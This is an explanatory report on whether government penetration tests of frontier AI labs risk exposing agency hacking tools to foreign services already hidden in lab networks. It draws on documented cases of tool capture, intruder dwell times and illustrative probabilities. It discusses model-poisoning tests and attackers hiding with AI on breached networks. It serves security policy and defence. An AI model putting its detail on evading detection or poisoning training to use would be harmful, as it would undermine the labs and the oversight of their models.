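# Whether Government Attack Tests of AI Developers Could Expose Agency Hacking Tools to Foreign Intruders

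## Government attack tests of AI developers and the case for holding tools back

Frontier AI developers, or labs, train the most capable AI models. A lab stores each model as weights, the numbers the model learns in training, and anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. Foreign intelligence services therefore have good reason to break in, either to steal a model or to tamper with it during training. One way to learn whether a lab could keep them out is to attack it on purpose. Security specialists routinely do this for other companies and call it red teaming or penetration testing. With the owner's permission, a team tries to break into a network and then reports how it got in.

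A live test is an authorised attack of this kind on the network a lab's engineers use every day, rather than on a copy of it. Several kinds of team could run one, but it poses a special difficulty for government units that ordinarily hack foreign networks, such as military cyber units or the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence for the United States. These units depend on secret tools for their work abroad. If a rival state's intelligence service is already hidden in the lab's network, the test may let that service watch the tools in use.

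### Why a lab would want a government attacker

Labs can already buy red teaming, but no commercial service can fully imitate a well-resourced state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, grades attackers by "operational capacity" (OC) and places such states at OC5. Commercial teams can generally imitate persistent non-state groups (OC3) and some leading hacking institutions (OC4). There is also no common standard yet for red teaming at OC5, so a lab that believes it could hold off a state has no reliable way to show it.

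The grades differ widely in the resources they assume an attacker has. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give an OC3 attacker roughly ten experienced people and up to $1 million, and an OC4 attacker about a hundred people, a year and up to $10 million. For the top grade, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for several years on a budget of up to $1 billion, a hundred times the OC4 maximum. Their document, dated March 2026, is a first draft of a standard for "Security Level 5", meaning protection that could plausibly defeat the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

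The draft by Thiergart and colleagues assumes an attacker with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and access built up over decades. These matter more here than people or money, because a security firm can hire more staff but cannot buy either of them. A faithful imitation of such an attacker would need techniques that outsiders have never seen, and the organisations that have them are intelligence agencies and military cyber units. The attacker's decades of access are also a reason to hold those techniques back, because the attacker may have got into the lab, or one of its suppliers, long before anyone schedules a test.

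*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists what government teams would add to commercial testing. Some draw on classified intelligence about how particular states operate, which lets them copy the methods of Chinese or Russian services while protecting the sources of that intelligence. Government teams also have experience with complex and isolated networks, and their tests last longer. Commercial engagements typically last two to three months, whereas the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency, spent eight months testing one federal agency, posing as a sophisticated state attacker and looking for ways to move on to other systems.

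CISA afterwards published an advisory about that operation. A red team that can describe its work in public has little to lose if someone was watching. But "government red team" also covers units that keep secret hacking tools, so the risk of exposure depends largely on who runs the test. A CISA team working with known techniques would give a lab a long and demanding test at almost no risk to secret tools.

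### Testing a model is a different exercise

Much of the 2026 news about the NSA and AI companies concerned tests of models, which are easy to confuse with tests of labs. A model test measures what an AI system can do, such as whether it can find and use flaws in other people's software, while a live test of a lab measures whether an outsider can get into the company that built the system.

The legal basis for the model tests is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June. The order directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. However, they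 cannot opt out of the benchmarking and may never learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in early August that the White House had settled the voluntary framework.

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all AI models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or using it to test classified networks. VandeHei (2026) reported in December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. None of these arrangements involves an attack on a developer's network, and the executive order doesn't provide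 for one.

In the year's best-known exercise, US intelligence agencies and the developer Anthropic used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in sensitive government systems. An unnamed official said that the model identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner had earlier said at a hearing that the tool broke into almost all the classified systems within hours. Whichever account is more accurate, the exercise did not test how well Anthropic's own network would withstand an attack by a state.

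### Proposals for live tests, and the public record

The idea of having government hackers test the labs predates the executive order. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) urged the NSA to work directly with every frontier lab on security, including "very robust pentesting", alongside private red teams. They also judge that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the US frontier labs, and that other powers probably have as well. If they are right, NSA testers would be working in networks where the agency's main rival is already present.

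Banerjee and Aarne have since worked out a fuller plan. They worry about model integrity, because an attacker might secretly alter a model so that it works badly or serves the attacker's interests. The attacker would usually have to break into the lab's systems before corrupting the training process. Few teams are good at both, so Banerjee and Aarne split the exercise. Intelligence community teams would try to gain unauthorised access to training data, computing clusters and development pipelines. Specialist security firms would assume that some access already exists and try to poison the model.

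The two halves have different targets. For the poisoning half, Banerjee and Aarne recommend replica pipelines and isolated clusters, because an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. They concede that this makes the test somewhat less realistic. They place no such restriction on the intelligence teams, and that half is meant to check whether the lab's actual defences hold, so it amounts to a live test.

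The programme would begin with one or two large companies as volunteers. Two or three more could join in the second year. By the third, participation could become mandatory for frontier developers that hold federal contracts above a certain value or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. The plan's schedule does not show that this growth also increases the risk to the testers' tools. An agency that uses the same tools at each lab exposes them to every network's defences, staff and possible intruders, and could lose them at any one lab.

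Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results, so that adversaries cannot use them as a guide, and sharing anonymised lessons among the participating companies. Classification protects the written findings but does much less to protect the traces an attack leaves in the lab's logs, memory and network recordings, which sit on systems the agency does not control. Their precedent, a 1997 Pentagon exercise called Eligible Receiver, did not raise this problem because the NSA team used only publicly available tools.

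As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an offensive government unit conducting a live test of a frontier lab. Mitch and colleagues (2025) treat red-team help from the NSA and CISA as something the government could offer labs, either voluntarily or as a compliance check under a future law. They list penetration testing among the services of the NSA's AI security centre, but for defence contractors. The centre's current public page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, describes partnerships with industry and the development of good practice, and does not mention attacks on labs.

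The silence is weak evidence that no test has taken place. Both the agency and the lab would have reasons to keep a test quiet, and the government and the labs have kept secrets before. VandeHei reports that the administration and the leading labs talked privately for months about AI progress towards breaking encryption before any of it came out. Because of the silence, outsiders cannot check which tools an agency brought to a lab or held back. The claim that agencies hold back their best capabilities in such tests therefore rests on reasoning about their incentives and on evidence from other kinds of hacking operation.

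### What an agency tool consists of

An agency tool is anything a cyber unit uses to hack and keeps secret. A unit can lose one part of a tool and keep the rest, so it helps to consider each part separately. A part is "burned" once others can recognise, block or copy it.

The exploit is the code that uses a software flaw to let an attacker into a system, or to give an attacker already inside more privileges. The most prized kind, the zero-day exploit, uses a flaw the software's maker does not know about. If defenders capture it and tell the maker, the maker can issue a fix, and the exploit then stops working against every target that installs the fix. The agency may be worse off if a rival service captures the exploit and tells nobody, because the rival can then use the same flaw, perhaps against the agency's own country, while the agency still believes the secret is safe.

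An implant is software that an attacker leaves on a machine to keep access and carry out commands. Defenders who obtain one can turn its features into a signature, a rule that detection software runs automatically, and search for it elsewhere. Finding an implant can therefore expose older operations that use it. If an agency uses the same implant in a California lab and a foreign ministry, a rival that recognises it in the lab can find it in the ministry, where it may have been collecting intelligence for years. It is easy to alter the file so that it no longer matches a simple fingerprint, but changing how the implant behaves can mean rewriting much of it.

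Operators use control servers to send commands to implants and receive data back. These servers are the easiest part to replace, since an agency can rent new ones. But once defenders know a server's address, they can block it and search old network records for every other machine that contacted it. If an agency uses the same server for a test and a real operation, discovery of the test can expose the operation.

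Operators' working methods include the order in which they do things, how they move between machines, how they hide, and which of the target's own administrative programs they use instead of malicious software, a practice known as living off the land. Defenders cannot patch a working method, and blocking it may be impractical if it relies on programs they need themselves. When a method is exposed, a rival learns what to look for and may recognise the same unit in later operations. The agency would have to retrain its people to recover.

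A government unit could hold back some of its capabilities and still use others. For example, it could bring skilled operators but rent new servers, write a disposable implant, and use only publicly known flaws. The lab would still face a serious attack, but it would learn little about how it would fare against a previously unknown exploit.

### The argument in premises

The case for holding tools back runs as follows.

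1. The lab may already host a hidden intruder, a foreign service with undetected access through its network, its suppliers or its equipment. The evidence is in "How likely it is that a lab already hosts a foreign intruder", and "Searching the lab for intruders before a test" deals with how far a tester can reduce the doubt.
2. A live test puts agency tools within reach of that intruder, of the vendor of the lab's detection software, or of an insider. Three sections cover these routes: "How a rival service can observe or capture a tool in use", "How a lab's detection software can pass tools to its vendor" and "Exposure through insiders". A fourth, "How shared indicators spread the means of detecting a tool", follows what happens after a first discovery.
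3. Exposure is costly. The evidence is in "What exposure costs and when a test is still worth it".
4. Therefore the agency withholds its best tools. "Whether this risk alone explains withheld capabilities" sets this conclusion against rival explanations.

Either of the first two premises can be true without the other. A vendor or an insider can obtain a tool in a lab that no foreign service has entered, so a network search that finds no intruder would not rule out all the risk. Conversely, a foreign service that reads the sales staff's email may be unable to see an exploit running on the lab's training cluster.

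The third premise, that exposure would be harmful, is not enough to establish the conclusion, because agencies accept the same risk against foreign targets when the intelligence seems worth it. The argument also has to assume that a lab test offers the agency too little in return, and that the agency cannot reduce the risk easily enough by other means, such as searching the network first or attacking a replica. Either assumption could be false for a particular lab or tool.

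Withholding tools can also mislead the lab about how secure it is. *AI Security Priorities* warns that red teaming can create a false sense of security when organisations restrict what the attackers may do. An agency that withholds its best exploits imposes a similar restriction, and the lab may not know it. A lab that repels such a team has evidence only that it can resist that team with those tools. That team may be closer to an OC4 attacker than to the billion-dollar operation in the SL5 draft.

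## How likely it is that a lab already hosts a foreign intruder

People who say that spies are "inside" the AI labs may mean that a foreign service is trying to get in, that it has already penetrated a lab somewhere, if only by reading one employee's email, or that it can see the machines a live test would touch. The third kind of access is the one that puts agency tools at risk, and it has the least public evidence behind it.

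States almost certainly target frontier labs. Outsiders have got into parts of OpenAI several times, once through software that a North Korean group had tampered with. Nothing on the public record shows a foreign service hiding in a frontier lab today. An agency planning a test still can't assume the network is clean, because spies in comparable companies often stay hidden for months, and OpenAI kept one break-in quiet for more than a year.

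### Known incidents

In the best-known break-in at a frontier lab, a hacker got into the online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed confidential work in 2023. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) summarises the New York Times report that revealed it. The hacker copied details of how the company designs its technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they did not tell the police because they did not believe the hacker had links to a foreign government.

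That belief is hard to assess. According to the security news site OODA Loop, the executives took the hacker for a private individual and did not inform the FBI, so the public has only the company's own judgement to go on. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a programme manager at OpenAI, afterwards wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to prevent theft by China and other adversaries. The breach proves that an outsider could read a lab's internal discussions, but it is poor evidence of whether states have broken in.

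The incident closest to a state intrusion happened in March 2026. Hackers took over the account of a developer who maintains Axios, a popular open-source software package, and published two versions with a hidden backdoor. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group it tracks as UNC1069. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an automated process at OpenAI, which helps sign the company's Mac applications, downloaded and ran one of these versions. The process had access to the certificate that identifies the applications as genuine. OpenAI believes that nobody misused the certificate but decided to replace it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* (2026). North Korean code therefore ran inside a frontier lab, but the attackers had poisoned a package that many companies use, and there is no public sign that they targeted OpenAI in particular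 or kept access to its systems.

On 11 May, a similar attack compromised TanStack, another set of open-source packages (CyberInsider, 2026). This time the malicious code reached two OpenAI employees' devices. The intruders got into some of the company's internal code repositories and stole a few credentials (Windows Report, *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*). The company found no evidence that they had reached production systems or core intellectual property. OpenAI had begun introducing controls against this kind of attack after the Axios incident, but had not finished when the second attack came (OpenAI, 2026).

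Security researchers then showed that a small team could get equally far on purpose. In July 2026, staff at Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to find a flaw connected to Discourse, forum software from an outside supplier. They got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and eventually into the company's internal code environment. OpenAI fixed the flaws and paid them $6,500, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). A state with a thousand people and several years could presumably have found the same route, although nobody has shown that one did.

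In the most recent case, US authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan in October 2026. He is a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff had found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room, about two days after someone put it there. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that prosecutors later pointed to Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. The charge concerns the secret recording of conversations, and no court has found that Alfozan did it or worked for a foreign state. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported on 3 December that he was free on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors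 wanted a judge to revoke.

A recorder in a meeting room could capture talk about a coming test, but not an exploit. According to the complaint, executives discussed the company's dealings with government, among other subjects, in that room.

Other incidents are evidence of targeting but not of intrusion. Fortune (2024) reported that in 2024 a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to OpenAI's staff, but the company's filters blocked the emails. In 2026 a China-aligned group posed as an Anthropic employee to steal the logins of AI policy experts, according to research by the security company Proofpoint described in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). That attack did not involve Anthropic's network.

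Nearly all of these cases concern OpenAI. Attackers may prefer it, or it may publish more and attract more reporters than its rivals. The smaller number of known cases at other labs is not a reason to think those labs are safer.

### Testimony, outside assessments and opinion

The House Intelligence Committee held a public hearing on spying on AI labs on 21 July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told members that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, described Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms and said that US counterintelligence had fallen far behind. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) does not report any witness naming a penetrated lab. The witnesses were former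 officials, who may no longer see current intelligence and could not have discussed it in public if they did. Their testimony is good evidence that people who know the Chinese services expect them to target labs.

In April 2025, the consultancy Gladstone AI went further, judging it almost certain that China had penetrated every US frontier lab. Its founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, wrote the assessment over a year, interviewing national security officials, data-centre operators and former lab staff. They also visited a large technology company's data centre with former special forces personnel who specialise in cyber espionage. Perrigo describes their findings in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

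Most of the evidence concerns weak security at the labs. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that would have let a state steal model weights, and said that staff had reported one of them internally and then waited months for a fix. Many data-centre components come mostly or only from China, which could give Chinese intelligence services a way in through the equipment. Researchers also said that security had improved over the previous year but could not withstand an attack by a state. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated and did not reflect its current practice.

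The assessment also says that attackers stole intellectual property from a top US technology company's AI data centre. Perrigo's account does not name the company or the attacker, or give the date. The judgement that China is "almost certainly" inside therefore rests mainly on the inference that it has probably succeeded because it wants what the labs have, its services are skilled, and the labs' defences could not stop them. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gave Perrigo a similar argument, noting that criminal gangs had already reached the chipmaker Nvidia's intellectual property and that Chinese intelligence is far more capable than they are.

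This is a reasonable argument, and it makes some penetration over several years more likely than not. It gives much less support to the claim about "every lab", and it doesn't show whether an intruder is present on a given day or which machines the intruder can see. Gladstone advises the US government on AI security, so it benefits somewhat if the subject is seen as important, but that doesn't make the inference wrong.

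Josh Steinman's often-repeated bet that OpenAI "is completely penetrated by multiple intelligence agencies", and has been for some time, is weaker evidence. Steinman worked on the National Security Council in Trump's first term and now runs Galvanick, which sells security tools for industrial infrastructure and AI systems. He made the bet in an interview on the podcast World of DaaS, and Zero Hedge's *Ex-Trump NSC Official Fears OpenAI 'Completely Penetrated' By Multiple Spy Agencies* quotes it. The podcast's page, Summation with Auren Hoffman's *Galvanick CEO Josh Steinman*, lists foreign spies in technology companies among the topics. The quoted remarks include no incident, document or source to support the claim. They are the opinion of a well-placed person who sells protection against the danger he describes, and they add very little for a reader who already accepts that labs are attractive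 targets.

### What the labs say and do

Labs have acted as if they expect spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November Financial Times investigation, which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former NSA director, Paul Nakasone, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its superintelligence team in a building that other employees cannot enter.

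A company would take such steps whether it had caught a spy or only feared there might be one. Companies also have a commercial motive. OpenAI was already tightening its rules on sensitive information and its vetting of staff when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, and it then sped up the work, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The hiring shows that the labs take the danger seriously enough to spend money on it, but not whether they have found a spy.

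Anthropic was more specific in the filing for its stock market listing, telling investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more such applicants. It also warned that states might pressure staff after they join. It is unclear from Constantin's quotation of the filing whether any of these applicants was hired. "Exposure through insiders" covers what employees could do to a test and the case of Linwei Ding at Google.

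### How long intruders stay undetected

The labs' own record is so thin that the best evidence on how long a state can hide comes from other companies. Mandiant, a Google business, investigates break-ins for clients. Its report *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days between an intruder's arrival and discovery in 2025, across all kinds of intruder. For cyber espionage, the median was 122 days, or about four months. It was also 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities, much as Anthropic's suspect applicants tried to. The high-tech sector was the most frequent target, with 17% of incidents.

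In one espionage campaign, suspected Chinese groups installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM at US law firms, technology companies and providers of online software. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average. This is a mean, which a few very long stays can pull up, so it isn't directly comparable with the 122-day median. But the victims resemble a frontier lab more closely than the average Mandiant client does, and the intruders had aims similar to those of the attackers a lab would face. They downloaded source code and read the email of developers and system administrators.

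The intruders lasted so long partly because they installed the backdoor on network appliances and on the servers that manage virtual machines, which generally cannot run detection software. In several cases they later deleted it, and investigators learned of it only from old backups. At one company they installed a new copy after the investigation had begun and set it to stay inactive until a date months ahead. Attackers may be getting better at hiding. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) reports that Chinese hackers have started to run AI systems on the networks they breach, which Google says helps them stay hidden.

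The BRICKSTORM attackers could copy whole virtual machines from the server that managed them, including machines that held the company's passwords, without setting off the security software installed on them. Kutscher adds that spies who have broken into routers and similar devices can record passing traffic and pick out passwords. A team testing a lab from outside would probably have to go through equipment of this kind. The lab's training clusters may be less exposed, since a lab can separate them from its office network, and there is no public evidence that a foreign service has broken into one at any lab.

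All of these figures leave out intruders nobody has found, because Mandiant measures a stay from arrival to discovery. In a hypothetical group of nine intruders, companies find five, after 30, 60, 122, 200 and 400 days, and the other four are still hidden after more than 400 days. The published median would be 122 days, but the median for all nine would be 400.

Missing records can also make an intruder's stay look shorter than it was, because investigators may have to count from the oldest surviving trace. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, and in many BRICKSTORM cases the traces of the first break-in were gone by the time Mandiant arrived.

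A more important limit for a lab is that the figures cover only companies where somebody found an intruder, so they don't measure how many companies have one. The typical stay could be 122 days whether spies were in most technology firms or very few.

### An illustrative calculation

The chance that a lab already hosts an intruder depends on how often foreign services break in and how long they stay, and nobody has published how often they break into labs. Suppose, using an invented frequency, that a service breaks into a lab once every three years and stays for 122 days each time. It is then present on 122 of every 1,095 days, so a test on a randomly chosen date has about an 11% chance of happening while the service is there.

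Now suppose three services each have an 11% chance of access, independently of one another. Each is absent with probability 0.89, and all three are absent with probability 0.89³, or about 0.70. The chance that at least one is present is therefore

1 − 0.89³ ≈ 0.30, or about 30%.

Even with the same frequency of break-ins, the result depends heavily on how long the intruders stay. If they last 393 days, as in the BRICKSTORM cases, each service is present about 36% of the time and the chance of meeting at least one rises to 74%. If the lab finds them in 14 days, the chance falls to about 4%. The public evidence does not settle assumptions like this one, so it cannot support a precise probability for a real lab.

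The assumption of independence is also doubtful. The same unpatched server or careless supplier could let in several services, and a well-defended lab would be hard for all of them to enter. If the three always got in together or not at all, the chance that at least one is present would be 11%. The chance would be 33%, slightly above the 30% estimated under independence, if no two were ever present together, perhaps because the first one in fixed the vulnerability it had used.

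A more realistic case lies in between. Say there is a one in five chance that the lab's security is weak, in which case each service has a 35% chance of access, and otherwise each has a 5% chance. The average for each service is still 11%, but the chance that at least one has access is now about 26%. Correlation lowers the risk that there is any intruder, but raises the risk that if there is one, there are others. With these numbers, if one service has access, the chance that a particular second service does too rises from 11% to 24%, so an agency that learned of one foreign intruder would have reason to worry about others.

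An intruder in a lab's network may not be able to see the machines in the test. If one intruder in three could, a 30% chance of an intruder would mean roughly a 10% chance of an intruder who could watch. The one-in-three figure is again invented, and the agency can influence the real share through its choice of test. A test that runs from the public internet to the model weights crosses far more of the network than one that starts inside a single isolated cluster, so an intruder is more likely to be able to observe it.

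### What the labs' silence shows

No frontier lab has confirmed finding a state intruder in its network. A sceptic could fairly argue that, after several years of warnings, someone should have caught one by now.

The silence is evidence against the most extreme claims, such as Steinman's. If foreign services were constantly breaking into every lab, the labs or their contractors would have found some of the intrusions, and with several companies and thousands of staff involved, at least one case would probably have leaked. The silence is much weaker evidence against a single careful intruder at a particular lab, because the lab could not disclose an intrusion it had not detected.

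Labs may also not disclose the intrusions they do find. OpenAI disclosed both of the 2026 software attacks, but in each case it was replacing the certificates for its desktop applications, which affects customers. The 2023 hacker took only internal information, and the public learned of that breach from a newspaper more than a year later. A spy who copied research without affecting customers would be much more like the 2023 case.

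Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of an intruder is 30% before considering the lab's silence, and that a lab without an intruder never announces one. If a lab with an intruder would stay silent 90% of the time, its silence lowers the estimate only to about 28%. If it would stay silent half the time, the estimate falls to about 18%. The 90% figure seems closer to the truth for an intelligence service that hides well.

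An agency doesn't have to rely on public statements. It can ask the lab in confidence, check what it already knows about rival services' operations, and search for intruders itself. A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence of their absence than a lab's silence is, and "Searching the lab for intruders before a test" calculates how much stronger.

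## How a rival service can observe or capture a tool in use

A foreign service that is inside a lab's network during a live test may still capture nothing. Depending on its position there, it might get a working copy of an exploit, get recorded traffic that its engineers would have to decode, or learn only that somebody had attacked the lab. Intelligence services have taken tools from one another's operations for more than a decade, and researchers have reconstructed a few of these thefts in detail.

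### Fourth-party collection

Intelligence agencies call this practice fourth-party collection. *Walking in your enemy's shadow*, a 2017 paper by Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, then at the security company Kaspersky Lab, defines it as intercepting a foreign service's hacking activity. An agency's first three sources are its own collection, partner agencies, and companies such as internet providers, and a rival's operation is the fourth. *Fourth Party Opportunities*, an NSA slide presentation from the Snowden leaks, lists four ways to exploit a rival's operation: passive acquisition, active acquisition, repurposing the rival's tools, and stealing or sharing its victims, which means taking over or joining its access to a hacked machine.

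In passive collection, the collecting agency reads data as it travels between an implant and its control server, or between that server and the operators. Anyone with access to a cable, router or hosting company on the route can copy the traffic. Operators often relay their traffic through servers in several countries to hide their location, but each added server is another point where a collector can intercept it. Encryption helps only as long as the collector cannot get the keys, which may be stored on a poorly protected server. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu concede that outsiders cannot observe passive collection, so their account of it rests on leaked documents and reasoning.

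In the active form, an agency breaks into the machines that run the operation, usually the control servers. It can then log what the operators do and copy any exploits and implants they have stored there for later use. Hackers are often no better than their victims at monitoring their own servers. When Kaspersky researchers obtained a disk image of the main server of a group called NetTraveler, they found a backdoor that someone else had apparently installed, since the group already controlled the server and did not need one.

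The clearest official account of active collection concerns Turla, a Russian group. The NSA (2019), working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reported that Turla had broken into the systems Iranian hackers used to run their operations. Turla took lists of the Iranians' victims, their passwords, recordings of their keystrokes and the code it needed to build its own versions of their implants. It also had the cryptographic keys to control implants the Iranians had already installed. Turla still did not know where all the Iranian tools were. According to one recovered log, it checked more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian backdoor.

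According to Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024), the hacking group Turla used the tools or infrastructure of at least six other groups in seven years, which Microsoft considers unusual but not unique. In a test of an AI lab, the agency's control servers would therefore be a target too. A rival that could not get into the lab's training cluster might attack the server the testers use to reach it, and an intruder elsewhere in the lab's network could learn that server's address from network records.

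### Buckeye

In the two most detailed public cases of tool capture, Chinese groups acquired tools from the Equation Group, which researchers believe is the NSA's Tailored Access Operations unit. An unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing Equation Group tools in August 2016 and released a large final batch in April 2017, so investigators can compare the originals with the tools the Chinese groups used.

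According to Symantec's *Buckeye*, a Chinese group of that name attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, using its own exploit tool, Bemstour, to install a variant of DoublePulsar, an Equation backdoor. An hour later it used Bemstour against an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers did not release DoublePulsar for another year. Bemstour exploited two Windows flaws that were zero-days at the time.

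Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar could target newer versions of Windows than the one the Shadow Brokers leaked, and it had an extra layer of disguise that the original developers may have added. These differences count against the idea that Buckeye had early access to the Shadow Brokers' collection, though the dates alone do not rule it out. Buckeye also never used FuzzBunch, the framework Equation operators used to manage their tools, so it seems to have had only a few of them. Symantec thought it possible that Buckeye had built its own version from traces in captured network traffic, perhaps after observing an Equation attack. It found less technical support for the possibilities that Buckeye had got into a badly secured Equation server or that a rogue member of the Equation Group had leaked the tools.

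Lechtik and Grossman (2019), in *UPSynergy*, analyzed Bemstour at the security company Check Point and found several signs that its developers had worked from recorded network traffic. Computers that share files over a Windows network label each connection with identifying numbers. Bemstour used fixed numbers from a particular range, as if someone had copied them from a recording. It also contained fragments of messages that it never sent, and what looked like a computer name and a username unrelated to its function. Buckeye had found a new flaw of its own to make the exploit work on newer versions of Windows. The Equation Group already had a tool that did this, so Buckeye probably would not have looked for another flaw if it had possessed the original.

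Buckeye seems to have got more of the backdoor than of the exploit. Lechtik and Grossman think it reused the DoublePulsar code largely unchanged, inside its own wrapper. If they are right, a rival that records an attack can get an almost complete implant but still has to work out the exploit itself. Buckeye's engineers could do that because they understood undocumented parts of Windows file sharing well. A less skilled group with the same recording might have failed.

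The European Union's computer emergency team, CERT-EU, was more cautious in its memo *Gothic Panda possibly used DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers leak* (2019), which uses another name for Buckeye. It pointed out that no other source had corroborated Symantec's findings and that nobody knew how Buckeye had obtained the tool. It thought an Equation computer was an unlikely source, because Buckeye had apparently redeveloped the tool rather than copied its files. It thought Buckeye had more plausibly found the tool on a machine that both groups had hacked, or in traffic it could read.

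Lechtik and Grossman published their analysis four months after the memo. It gives the traffic theory the second examination it had lacked, though they admit that they cannot prove the theory. They also lean towards a different location for the capture, thinking that Buckeye more probably recorded an attack on a Chinese machine it was monitoring than one on a foreign victim it had hacked, but they offer little evidence for this. The location matters a great deal for a lab, because an intruder hidden there would be in the same position as Buckeye on a foreign victim's machine.

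### Jian and EpMe

*The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, February 2021), by two other Check Point researchers, describes a case in which a Chinese group had obtained Equation files, not just a recording. The researchers studied an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to the group APT31, and named it Jian. It gives an attacker who is already on a Windows machine full control of it, and uses the same flaw as EpMe, an Equation exploit that dates from 2013 at the latest.

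Two teams can find the same flaw independently, so Itkin and Cohen looked for matching details that exploiting the flaw did not require. Both exploits open a window named "h", use the same coordinates and print-job number, and contain the same two-character string, which speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean told them was meaningless. Their own reconstruction of EpMe still worked when they changed such values, so two developers would have had no technical reason to pick the same ones.

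Other details show that Jian was copied from EpMe. Jian includes code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The Equation Group needed this code because EpMe shared a module with another of its exploits, which did work on Windows 2000. APT31 seems to have kept the code without understanding why it was there. A debugging message in Jian also refers to an "overflow", a kind of bug unrelated to this flaw. Equation Group exploits had used "h" as a window name since at least 2008.

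The core of Jian has a compilation date of 27 October 2014, and the finished tool dates from May 2015. Lockheed Martin's incident response team caught Jian and reported it to Microsoft, which may mean that APT31 had used it against an American target. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017. Compilation dates can be forged, but the Shadow Brokers did not publish EpMe until April 2017, after the fix, so APT31 cannot have copied EpMe from the public leak.

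Jian contains traces of both the 32-bit and the 64-bit version of EpMe, and Itkin and Cohen conclude that APT31 had the files of both. They suggest that APT31 may have captured them when the Equation Group attacked a Chinese target, when it attacked a third party's network that APT31 was also monitoring, or by breaking into the Equation Group's own infrastructure. Check Point's shorter summary, *Jian*, calls these routes a hypothesis. Nothing in the code favours one route over another, so the case is strong evidence that a rival captured the files but almost no evidence of where it did so.

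### What each position in a lab would yield

An intruder on a router or another network device can record traffic. That may be enough to recover an exploit, as Buckeye's case suggests and the NSA's own experience seems to confirm. Techdirt's *Snowden Documents Show NSA Can't Keep Its Eyes On Its Own Papers* (2015) quotes a leaked agency text in which the writer recalls another group using its own zero-day successfully against a target it shared with the NSA. The NSA "got the 0 day out of passive" and repurposed it. The writer gives no names or dates, so outsiders can't check the story, but it is an insider's account of the kind of loss a tester would fear.

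How much a foreign service can read on a network link depends on who controls the link. CyberScoop reported that Turla targeted foreign embassies in Moscow through local internet providers and could read most of their browsing in plain text, including some credentials. Microsoft's researchers think the campaign probably relied on Russia's lawful interception system. A foreign service has no such system in California and would have to hack a provider or the lab's own equipment. This is plausible because the BRICKSTORM intruders hid on network equipment, but encryption would still conceal much of the traffic.

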